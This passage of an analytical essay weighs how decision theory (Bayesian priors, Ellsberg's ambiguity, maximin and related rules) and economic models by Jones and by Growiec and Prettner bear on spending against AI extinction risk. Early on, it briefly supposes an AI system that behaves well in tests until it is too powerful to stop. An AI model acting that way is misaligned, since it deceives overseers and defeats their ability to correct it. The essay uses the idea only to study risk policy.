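| 10% | 31% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 51% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The person who starts at zero stays there because, as Savage noted, no amount of evidence can change such an opinion. The others' estimates converge, though the sceptic who started at 0.1% needs five worrying results to reach even odds.

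They converge only because the two theories predict different experimental results. Some researchers fear a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. A theory that predicts this makes good behaviour in early tests about as likely as the reassuring theory does, so passing a thousand tests would barely change anyone's credence. On this part of the question, the rejoinder stands. Giving up probabilities wouldn't help, because the evidence would be just as uninformative to someone who avoided numbers. But two people who disagree about such a theory may have only their priors to argue from.

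### From a person to a state

Even if a person may reasonably believe a given probability of extinction, the Bayesian reply doesn't show that a state may impose restrictions based on it. Savage's code of consistency applies to one person, and neither his theorem nor the betting argument gives anyone a reason to adopt somebody else's credence. Alexander mainly argues that informed people should be free to tell the rest of us what they think. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they object only when a state restricts people based on numbers that those people could reasonably reject. Hickman argues that forecasts can inform policy, but a forecast can inform officials without being enough to justify a ban.

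The argument from implied probabilities is also weaker for a legislature than for a person, because a legislature may not satisfy even Savage's first postulate. Suppose three equal parties rank a licensing law, a safety fund and doing nothing. The first party prefers them in that order. The second prefers the fund, then doing nothing, then the law. The third prefers doing nothing, then the law, then the fund. Majorities would choose the law over the fund, the fund over doing nothing, and doing nothing over the law. No single probability and utility could produce that cycle, so the legislature has no implied extinction probability, although each party may have one.

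## The view that ignorance needs more than one number

A person who satisfies Savage's postulates assigns a single probability to each event, even events they know almost nothing about. The economist Daniel Ellsberg suspected that many careful people would reject this standard once they saw what it required, and he argued this using imaginary urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

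### Choices that fit no probability

Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but you don't know how many of each. You bet on a colour and win $100 if you draw it. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black.

If this preference reflected probabilities, red and black would each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Knight had discussed much the same urn and expected people to bet as if the colours were equally likely.

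Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Chance of winning $100 |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. They also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so both times they pick the bet whose chance they know. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. The first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the other two, so it should not affect either choice.

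Ellsberg let people reconsider their answers, and many reasonable people kept them, including Savage, whom Ellsberg said he had been reluctant to test again. These were informal conversations, not controlled experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many later experiments found the same pattern, though some suggest it is less common than people think. It also describes a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect a stranger who offers a bet of having rigged it. If so, the choices come from a sensible habit and are compatible with ordinary probabilities.

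Ellsberg thought people were responding to what he called ambiguity, which depends on how much information they have and how reliable and consistent it is. He thought ambiguity would be high where people's expectations differ widely, as they do about AI-caused extinction.

A Bayesian will object that this counts the bad possibilities twice. Someone's best estimate already includes every reason to fear that the urn holds few black balls, so they should act on it without extra caution. Ellsberg imagined the reply that a person may know how little evidence supports their best estimate. They would bet pennies on it, but with more at stake they also want to know how badly they might do if it is wrong. Ellsberg claimed only that nobody had shown this attitude to be foolish, not that he had proved it rational.

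Urn examples may make the Bayesian position look better than it is, because 50% is a natural guess when there are two colours and no other information. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, point out that most real problems have no such symmetry. They imagine a man of 70 who looks up his risk of heart disease over the next ten years. Five medical calculators gave figures from 25% to 53%, although heart disease is common and doctors have plenty of data on it. Gilboa and Marinacci think that if he has no good reason to prefer one figure, it is more rational to admit this than to pick one and treat it as his belief.

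### Rules for choosing with many probabilities

Defenders of imprecise probability represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, and the person's state of belief consists of all the members' opinions. The hard part is deciding what to do when the members disagree.

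The oldest rule, maximin, uses no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Ellsberg noted that this can't explain people's choices between bets on his urns, because every bet might pay nothing, so a person following maximin would be indifferent between them.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler applied the same caution to expected utility. In their rule, a person calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. For the three-colour urn, this rule gives the common choices. The person bets on red over black, because the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for red and zero for black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because the worst chance is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second.

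Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if following this rule. One of the axioms says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on yellow gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn's split between the two colors. The coin removes the ambiguity, but nobody can hedge against extinction in this way.

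Ellsberg himself preferred a compromise, which values an option at a weighted average of its expected value under the best estimate and its lowest expected value. The more confident a person is in the best estimate, the more weight it gets. If the best estimate is that the urn holds equal numbers of black and yellow balls, and it gets a quarter of the weight, a bet on black is worth as much as a known 8% chance of winning. If a sample from the urn raises that weight to three quarters, the bet is worth as much as a known 25% chance.

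In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a gentler rule. A person gives each probability in the set a weight and works out the option's expected utility under each one. Before averaging the results, they apply a function that makes low results count for more. Suppose a person gives equal weight to chances of 0%, 33% and 67% that the ball is black, and the function is the square root. The average of the three square roots is about 0.46, and squaring that gives about 22%. The person therefore values a bet on black as much as a bet with a known 22% chance of winning, although the average chance is 33%. If the function were a straight line, the person would be an ordinary Bayesian.

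The smooth rule still requires a person to assign probabilities, because every member of the committee needs a weight. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from axioms and study a special case in which the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probability. That assumption suits an urn from which people can keep drawing balls, but not extinction, which can happen only once.

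### Paying 2% of income to remove the risk

To see how the rules differ, suppose that people can eliminate the risk of AI-caused extinction by giving up 2% of their income, and that they know only that the risk is between 0.01% and 10%. Suppose also that each person values survival at $10 million, in line with the value of a statistical life, and extinction at zero. Someone who earns $90,000 a year would pay $72,000 over 40 years, ignoring discounting. The payment breaks even at a risk of 0.72%, which is within the range.

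| | Pay | Don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | $9,928,000 | $0 |
| Expected value if the risk is 0.01% | $9,928,000 | $9,999,000 |
| Expected value if the risk is 10% | $9,928,000 | $9,000,000 |

Both maximin and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favour paying, but they differ on how much more a person should pay. Under maximin, the person should pay up to the point where life is no better than death, even if the risk is at most one in a billion. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the limit is $1 million, about 28% of the person's future income.

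They also differ if the payment only halves the risk. Extinction is then the worst outcome whether or not people pay, so maximin ranks the two options equally. That makes maximin a poor guide to AI safety, where nobody can promise to remove the whole risk. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the measure is still worth roughly $500,000 per person, because it cuts the highest risk from 10% to 5%.

A stricter rule recommends an option only if it is better under every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice objectively rational, and a choice by Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule subjectively rational. Paying 2% of income fails the stricter test because it is a bad deal at 0.01%, but refusing to pay fails too. The rule would still recommend neither option if the price fell to 1.9%, because the break-even probability would still lie within the range. This indecision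 differs from indifference, since a Bayesian who was exactly indifferent at 2% would pay as soon as the price fell.

### Objections to preparing for the worst

Cass Sunstein rejects economists' common objection that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin, because it assumes the person has probabilities to work with. But he objects to maximin on other grounds. Precautions can be ruinously expensive. A society that pays to eliminate a single uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for dangers it knows to be 90% likely, and there may be hundreds of uncertain catastrophes. Taking precautions can also mean giving up large benefits, and Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

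A precaution may also create uncertain risks. A ban on genetically modified crops, for example, might deprive very poor people of cheap food. If advanced AI could prevent a deadly pandemic, a ban on AI would have a terrible worst case too, and it would be unclear which choice maximin recommends.

John Rawls, who made maximin famous in philosophy, recommended it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. Paying 2% of income comes close to meeting these conditions, but giving up advanced AI altogether does so only if people care little about the cures and wealth it might bring.

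These objections also apply to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, though with less force. Ten independent threats, each with a risk of up to 10%, could together have a 65% chance of killing everyone. Under the rule, each person should then be willing to pay up to $6.5 million to eliminate them all, more than the $3.6 million that our earner will ever make.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem, which Chandler also discusses, about bets offered one after another. Suppose you think the chance of some event is between 10% and 80%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet's lowest expected value across that range is below zero, so someone who applied Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to each separately would reject both. But anyone who took both would gain $5 whatever happened. Someone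 who knows both bets are coming can accept them as a pair, but governments often consider measures one at a time, and they could reject two policies that would have offset each other's risks.

### Belief, plausibility and a half-seen die

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks some of the disagreement about AI comes from asking for a probability at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) wants experts to say separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

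He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. These definitions of belief and plausibility come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

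Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third.

He applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, as these triplets show:

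| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

On these numbers, the groups agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Knowing this would help a government, which could look for better evidence of safety instead of arguing over scenarios of doom. But Lohn made up the triplets to show that such a pattern is possible. He thinks the groups' actual arguments make it more likely that the concerned group saw more evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics saw more evidence against it.

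The 250-fold gap in the example also depends on how Lohn turns a triplet into a probability. He divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, which leaves ignorance out:

probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*).

For the die, this gives 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3. The formula divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the known evidence. For the concerned group, this means extrapolating from 0.2% of the relevant evidence to the other 99.8%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance in effect acts like a prior of 50%, but if each hidden side has a 50% chance of bearing a star, the probability of rolling a star is 1/6 + ½ × 3/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

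As the table's last column shows, an even split would raise the sceptics' probability from 0.1% to about 25% and the concerned group's from 25% to about 50%, reducing the ratio between them from 250 to two. The triplets don't determine how to divide the ignorance, so neither conversion is the correct one and the analyst has to add an assumption. In this example, that assumption affects the probabilities more than the experts' judgments do.

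An analyst has the same freedom when combining experts' estimates. Lohn gives an example of two experts whose beliefs in catastrophe are 15% and 20%. If they are ignorant about the rest, their evidence combines to give a belief of 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. One standard rule discards the contradictory part and rescales what remains, giving a belief of 4.2%. Another counts the contradictory part as ignorance, giving a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. All of these rules treat the experts as independent, but AI experts often read the same papers, and Lohn would use a different method for them.

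Lohn admits that the existence of several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts who give belief and plausibility are still putting numbers on the unknowable, and may do so less accurately because they have had less practice. He mainly wants clearer communication, and he advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability but add two questions about the evidence on each side.

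That advice is sound, but people can't decide what to do from belief and plausibility alone. Gilboa and Marinacci note that most of the literature on such measures isn't about decisions. If we treat the sceptics' belief and plausibility as the ends of a range and apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, people who thought catastrophe had a 0.1% chance would give up half the value of their lives to prevent it. Plausibility is also easy to misread. In the concerned group's triplet, catastrophe has a plausibility of 99.85% and avoiding it 99.95%.

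### What officials mean by confidence

Intelligence analysts have long attached a level of confidence to their probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argue that "confidence" covers three different things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with more study.

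During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a particular compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama asked for more information, but by the spring of 2011 the analysts had run out of ways to get it. The evidence was still circumstantial and opinions differed, but waiting had become pointless and risky, so he ordered the raid. In 2007, President Bush had decided against striking a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor, although analysts were more confident in their case. The reactor was years from producing material for weapons, so there was time to learn more.

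To test whether officials use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied each aspect of confidence and the probability that the intelligence was right, for instance between 60% and 75% in the hostage case. Support for acting depended on the probability, on how far analysts disagreed and on whether more study might change the estimate. The effect of reliability narrowly missed statistical significance. The prospect of new information affected participants' judgments about whether to wait at least twice as much as it affected their other answers.

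So officials can use more than one number, at least in a short written scenario. The experiment doesn't show that they decide better when they do, and its probabilities were far higher than most estimates of AI-caused extinction. But a range leaves out the third aspect. Two governments might both put the risk between 0.01% and 10%. If one expects decisive experiments next year and the other expects none for decades, they have different reasons to wait.

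### Who sets the ends of the range?

A range replaces one made-up number with two, which can hardly satisfy critics of single probabilities. In the choice about 2% of income, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses only the top of the range, so a person who follows it makes the same choice as a Bayesian who is sure that the risk is 10%. Raising the top to 20% doubles the most they should pay, from $1 million to $2 million, while raising the bottom from 0.01% to 9% has no effect. If the range had to include every guess on Growiec and Prettner's list, which goes above 95%, the most they should pay would be more than $9.5 million.

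Ellsberg's compromise depends nearly as much on the worst case. A person who puts a quarter of the weight on a best estimate of 0.1% and the rest on a worst case of 10% acts as if the risk were about 7.5%. Cutting the best estimate to 0.01% barely changes this.

Ellsberg thought that a person's worst reasonable expectation would often be steadier than their best guess, which might change with their mood. This is true of his urn, where 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, so the chance of drawing black can't exceed 2/3. Nothing comparable limits the probability of extinction. Someone has to decide which estimates are reasonable, and the highest one they accept can determine the answer.

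Defenders of ranges can partly answer this by saying that the edge of a range is always somewhat blurred, but choosing 10% over 11% is less arbitrary than choosing 1% from everything between 0.01% and 10%. The exact ends also don't matter if the whole range lies above the break-even point, which is 0.4% for the $20,000 safety programme. This is a good reason to follow the economist Charles Manski, who argues that policy analysts should report intervals instead of feigning certainty. Intervals also help when they include the break-even point, because officials can then see that the evidence hasn't settled the matter. Officials still have to decide, and Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities, concedes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

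A modeller has to choose the ends of the range and can't simply include every probability from 0% to 100%. With the full range, people following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would pay almost anything to remove the risk. The range would also never narrow, because no evidence can change a probability that starts at 0% or 100%.

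## Does the model's answer only restate the modeller's prior?

Critics say that the budget or rule a model produces only restates the extinction probability the modeller assumed. One test is to change that probability, hold the other inputs fixed and measure how much the answer changes. The spending model in Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* is a good first case because it takes the probability as an input.

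### Consumption or safety

Jones got the idea from Covid-19. Americans responded to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3% by cutting back so much on normal economic activity that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If AI is at least that dangerous, a similar sacrifice might make sense. But nobody worked out whether 4% was the right amount, so Jones built a model instead of relying on the comparison.

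In the model, a typical person lives through a decade of danger and divides their income *y* between consumption and safety. At the end of the decade, AI either kills everyone or never will. The person chooses the safety spending *x* that maximizes

u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × βV.

The first term is the utility of what the person consumes during the decade. V is the value of the life that follows, β discounts that value because it comes later, and δ(*x*) is the extinction probability that remains after the person spends *x* on safety. The person should stop spending on safety when another dollar is worth more to them as consumption.

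Jones also needs a formula for how spending reduces the risk. He uses

δ(*x*) = *p* × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−α*x*)],

where *p* is the extinction probability if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the share of it that money can remove at all, and α (alpha) sets how quickly money does so. At baseline, money can remove half of the risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of that half. A risk of 1% would therefore fall to 0.75% after a year's GDP and to 0.625% after a second, and no amount of money would bring it below 0.5%.

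He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, then adopts 1% as a reasonable and fairly conservative benchmark without deriving it. He gives the period as two decades in one passage and about one decade in another.

With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then varied one input at a time:

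| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction probability of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Extinction probability of 2% | 23.2 |
| Value of a life $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
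| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Halving the probability has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. Making safety spending more effective can reduce the best budget, because people finish the useful work sooner. So the probability is one of several influential inputs, but people disagree about it far more than about the value of a life.

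### Trying other probabilities

With Jones's other inputs at their baseline values, the best share of GDP, *s*, roughly solves

e^(6.93*s*) = 416 × *p* × (1 − *s*)².

The left side grows as people use up the cheapest ways of reducing risk. The right side shrinks as they give up more consumption and miss it more. The number 416 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 120, where 0.5 is the removable share of the risk and 120 is Jones's rounded value, in years of consumption, for the remaining life after the decade.

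The figures below come from putting other probabilities into this equation and are not Jones's. Several of those probabilities come from surveys that asked about the period to 2100, not about one decade.

| Extinction probability | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.4 |
| 0.38% | 5 |
| 3% | 27 |
| 12% | 41 |

The critics are largely right that the size of the budget restates the modeller's prior. Someone who puts the risk at 12% should spend about eight times as much as someone who puts it at 0.38%, and nothing in the model helps them decide who is right. Spending rises throughout that range, though more slowly than the probability, which is 32 times higher at the top than at the bottom.

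Whether to spend anything depends less on the assumed probability. The best budget is zero below a probability of 1 ÷ 416, or about 0.24%, and positive above it. People who put the probability at 0.38%, 3% and 12% can therefore agree to start, as they can with the $20,000 programme. Here, though, the threshold applies to the first dollar, so they can still disagree about how large the programme should become.

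### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The pattern in these results is more reliable than their level, because Jones's model appears to undercount the cost of safety.

At baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the extinction probability by a quarter of a percentage point. If each life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $85,000 per person, or $56,000 if we use consumption instead of GDP, as Jones does when he calibrates the model. Yet the model's answer is to spend even more, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. This answer also conflicts with the simple arithmetic in Jones's introduction, which suggests people might pay 5% to 10% of their income a year to remove a 1% risk completely. In the model, they pay 15.8% a year for a decade to remove a third of it.

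The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. A period in the model lasts ten years, so income and safety spending are amounts per decade. But Jones enters the value of a life as 180, which is the number of *years* of average consumption that $10 million would pay for. In decades, it should be 18. As a result, the model treats a decade of safety spending as if it were one year's.

If we correct this, 416 becomes about 42 and the threshold rises from 0.24% to 2.4%. At Jones's baseline of 1%, the best safety budget is then zero. At 3% it is about 2.5% of GDP, and at 12% it is about 18%. Of the dozen cases Jones reports, only the one that includes a future generation would still justify any spending. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

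This doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste. Jones guessed that a year's entire GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk, which is pessimistic if cheap precautions exist. But the mistake could not have occurred if, as critics charge, the model only restated Jones's 1% probability. The recommendation also depended on several other assumptions, and because Jones published all of them, a reader can find the one that fails.

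### Ten million planners, each of them certain

Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation. He drew the extinction probability at random from between 0% and 2%, with every value equally likely, and drew the value of a life, the length of the dangerous period and the effectiveness of spending from their own ranges. Across 10 million draws, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

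Jones then raised the upper limit of the probability range from 2% to 10%. The average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of draws with no spending fell from 33% to 13%. Pindyck's complaint about climate simulations applies here because Jones learned nothing new about AI between the two runs. The 65% is the share of Jones's chosen combinations for which spending 1% of GDP is right, not the probability that it is right.

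The averages are also odd because Jones takes them over what 10 million planners would do, each certain of the inputs in its own draw, while a government is a single planner that doesn't know which draw is true.

Suppose that the extinction probability is either 0% or 2%, with equal chances. By Jones's published figures, a planner who is sure of 0% spends nothing and a planner who is sure of 2% spends 23.2% of GDP, so the average is 11.6%. Now take one planner who is unsure. Let *k*(*s*) be the fraction of the risk that remains after spending *s*. Her expected utility is

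u(1 − *s*) + [1 − (½ × 0% + ½ × 2%) × *k*(*s*)] × βV.

The probability appears only as a multiplier, so only the average of the two possibilities, 1%, matters. She should spend 15.8%, the same as a planner who is certain that the risk is 1%, and 11.6% is not the right amount for anyone in the example.

The same holds for any spread of probabilities that averages 1%, if the planner can't learn more before deciding. She can also replace the value of a life and the removable share of the risk with their averages, provided the inputs are independent. She can't do this with the effectiveness of spending, because it is in the exponent. If a single planner faces all of Jones's ranges, recalculating with his published equation gives a budget of about 11% of GDP instead of 8.1%, or about 27% instead of 20.7% when the probability can be as high as 10%. With the cost corrected, she would spend nothing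 in the first case.

A planner who dislikes ambiguity would prepare for the highest plausible risk instead of using an average probability. The economist Danial Lashkari raised this possibility in a conference discussion of the paper (Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*) and wrote out a version of the model with this rule, which comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler. If the risk lies between 0.01% and 10%, the planner prepares for 10% and, by Jones's published equation, spends about 39% of GDP.

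### A cutoff in place of a probability

*The A.I. Dilemma* contains one model that takes a probability as an input and another that gives a probability as its answer. In the first model, a society can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones tried chances of 1% and 2% a year and called these numbers "completely made up", which is a reason someone might prefer the second model.

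He first assumed logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the society should run the AI for 40 years. If people survive, they end up 55 times richer, but there is a one in three chance that everyone dies along the way. If the annual risk is 2%, the society should never switch the AI on.

The jump occurs because a year of life for an average American is worth about six years of consumption. At a 1% risk, the expected loss of life from one more year of AI is worth 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, so AI isn't worth using at all. At the lower risk, people continue until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. The critics' charge is strongest here, because doubling an invented number reduces the optimal period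 of AI use from 40 years to zero.

This model also assumes that consumption stays constant unless the AI is running. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension written for the effective altruism community, lets the economy grow without AI too, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

In his second model, Jones stopped guessing the probability and calculated the highest one-off risk that would be worth taking. The future without AI has 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. With a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2, his formula makes that future worth 325 years of today's consumption. AI that raises growth to 10% makes it worth 341.7, so the cutoff is

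1 − (325 ÷ 341.7) = 4.9%.

Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, which gives a cutoff of 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, a future with 10% growth is worth 458 and the cutoff rises to 29%.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
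|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter this much because AI could add years of life, and extinction could take them away. Jones wrote in a slide for a 2025 talk that each person dies of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. A richer person benefits less from more income but as much as ever from another decade of life.

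A lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from about 30% to 91%, because everyone in the long future would benefit from the lower death rate.

These cutoffs depend on beliefs about how much better life with AI would be, and economists have at least some evidence on those. Lashkari pointed to studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. In these studies, people who are 10% richer value their lives roughly 5% to 10% more, which implies a risk aversion between about 0.3 and 0.8, below every value in the table. In Jones's model, if risk aversion is 1 or below, any risk short of certain death is worth taking in exchange for infinite consumption.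 Jones finds this result unappealing and therefore prefers higher values, which many economists also use in other work.

Changing the assumed level of risk aversion can therefore move the cutoff from 2% to 35%, even if the assumptions about AI stay the same. Risk aversion is a better subject to dispute because data on wages, savings and insurance provide evidence about it, though only for incomes that people have had.

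### Which results survive a wide range of probabilities

Growiec and Prettner also calculated a cutoff for many combinations of growth, discounting and risk aversion. They focused on growth of 30% a year after AI takes over, a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5. In that case, a planner acting for everyone should let AI take over only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. At this level of risk aversion, the cutoff stays between 0.05% and about 0.3% for every growth rate and discount rate they tried. The cutoff is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

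These cutoffs apply to the risk of disaster *after* a takeover, which is much higher than the total risk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the total below 0.01%, which Growiec and Prettner illustrate with a 0.5% chance that AI takes over and about a 2% chance that a takeover ends in disaster. That 2% is seven times the cutoff. On their preferred assumptions, the planner reaches the same verdict for every estimate on their list. If this result held up, disagreement about the probability would hardly matter for whether to allow a takeover.

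This result, however, depends on an assumption unrelated to AI. The paper's utility formula measures consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to stay alive. The published cutoffs match a value of about 47,000 for consumption today, which is plausible in dollars but not as a multiple of subsistence. Under the formula, people that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from growth. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a value of 47,000 implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones's figure for the United States is six. Using Jones's figure with everything else unchanged raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The 2% risk in the LeCun illustration then becomes acceptable, and the estimates on the list no longer all lead to the same verdict.

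Another of their results does not require an estimate of p(doom). They ask how soon extinction would have to come for a planner to reject a takeover that is *certain* to cause it. On their preferred assumptions, the planner accepts the takeover only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, 42 years is enough. The first figure has the same problem with units, and few people would base policy on either, but they show how much discounting and risk aversion can affect the decision independently of p(doom).

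Growiec and Prettner's findings on how much consumption people would give up for safety are more reliable. For these they used logarithmic utility, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's figure. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. This second figure never fell below 10% for any growth or discount rate they tried.

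Growiec and Prettner present the second case as LeCun's low estimate, but its figure of about 2% is the risk after a takeover, while his total is 0.01%. By the same method, someone who also thinks a takeover has only a 0.5% chance would pay about 0.14% of consumption a year, which is roughly $26 billion for the United States alone. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since, but on this method even someone with one of the lowest estimates on the list has reason to think the 2020 amount was too low, if more spending would reduce the risk.

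### The other number nobody has measured

Whether spending can reduce the risk is as uncertain as the probability of extinction. Jones offers no data on how much of the risk spending can remove or how quickly. He calls one of his values plausible and, in the simulation, varies both so that spending removes anywhere from none to nearly all of the risk. Lashkari put two question marks beside this step and asked what the spending would consist of. In the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up when they stayed at home. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so people would have to give up some progress as well as spend money.

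The threshold is as sensitive to this assumption as the budget is to the probability. In Jones's published equation, the threshold is 0.24% if spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, 0.75% if it removes a fifth, and about 8% if it removes 2%. Two officials who both believe the risk is 1% can therefore disagree about whether to spend anything.

A model is useful here because it shows how the two unknowns fit together. In his slides, Jones says that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP on AI safety, or about $100 billion. That is $300 per person. At $10 million a life, the money is well spent if it lowers the extinction probability by 3 in 100,000, whether the probability started at 50% or at 0.1%. The starting level matters only because a programme can't remove more risk than there is:

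| Extinction probability | Share of the risk that $100 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30% |
| 0.001% | impossible |

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% might both find the condition in their row easy to meet, in which case they don't need to settle their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 0.001% can reject the programme without asking what it would do. For everyone in between, the decision depends on what $100 billion would achieve.

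On Jones's baseline assumptions, the $100 billion programme would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 100,000. That reduction is worth $115 per person, too little to justify the programme. But Jones set the curve relating spending to risk by imagining how much spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, and nobody knows whether the first $100 billion would follow it. Lashkari doubted the inputs but praised the paper and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. Researchers can collect some of the missing data by testing whether a safety method makes AI systems misbehave less often. They can't yet convert the results into a change in the chance of extinction, which the calculation needs to within a few parts in 100,000.

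## Are any extinction estimates better than guesses?

Jones's published equation implies that a country should spend about 5% of GDP a year on AI safety if the probability of extinction is 0.38%, and about 41% if the probability is 12%. Both probabilities come from the same forecasting tournament. An economist choosing between them would want to know whether either is better supported than the other.

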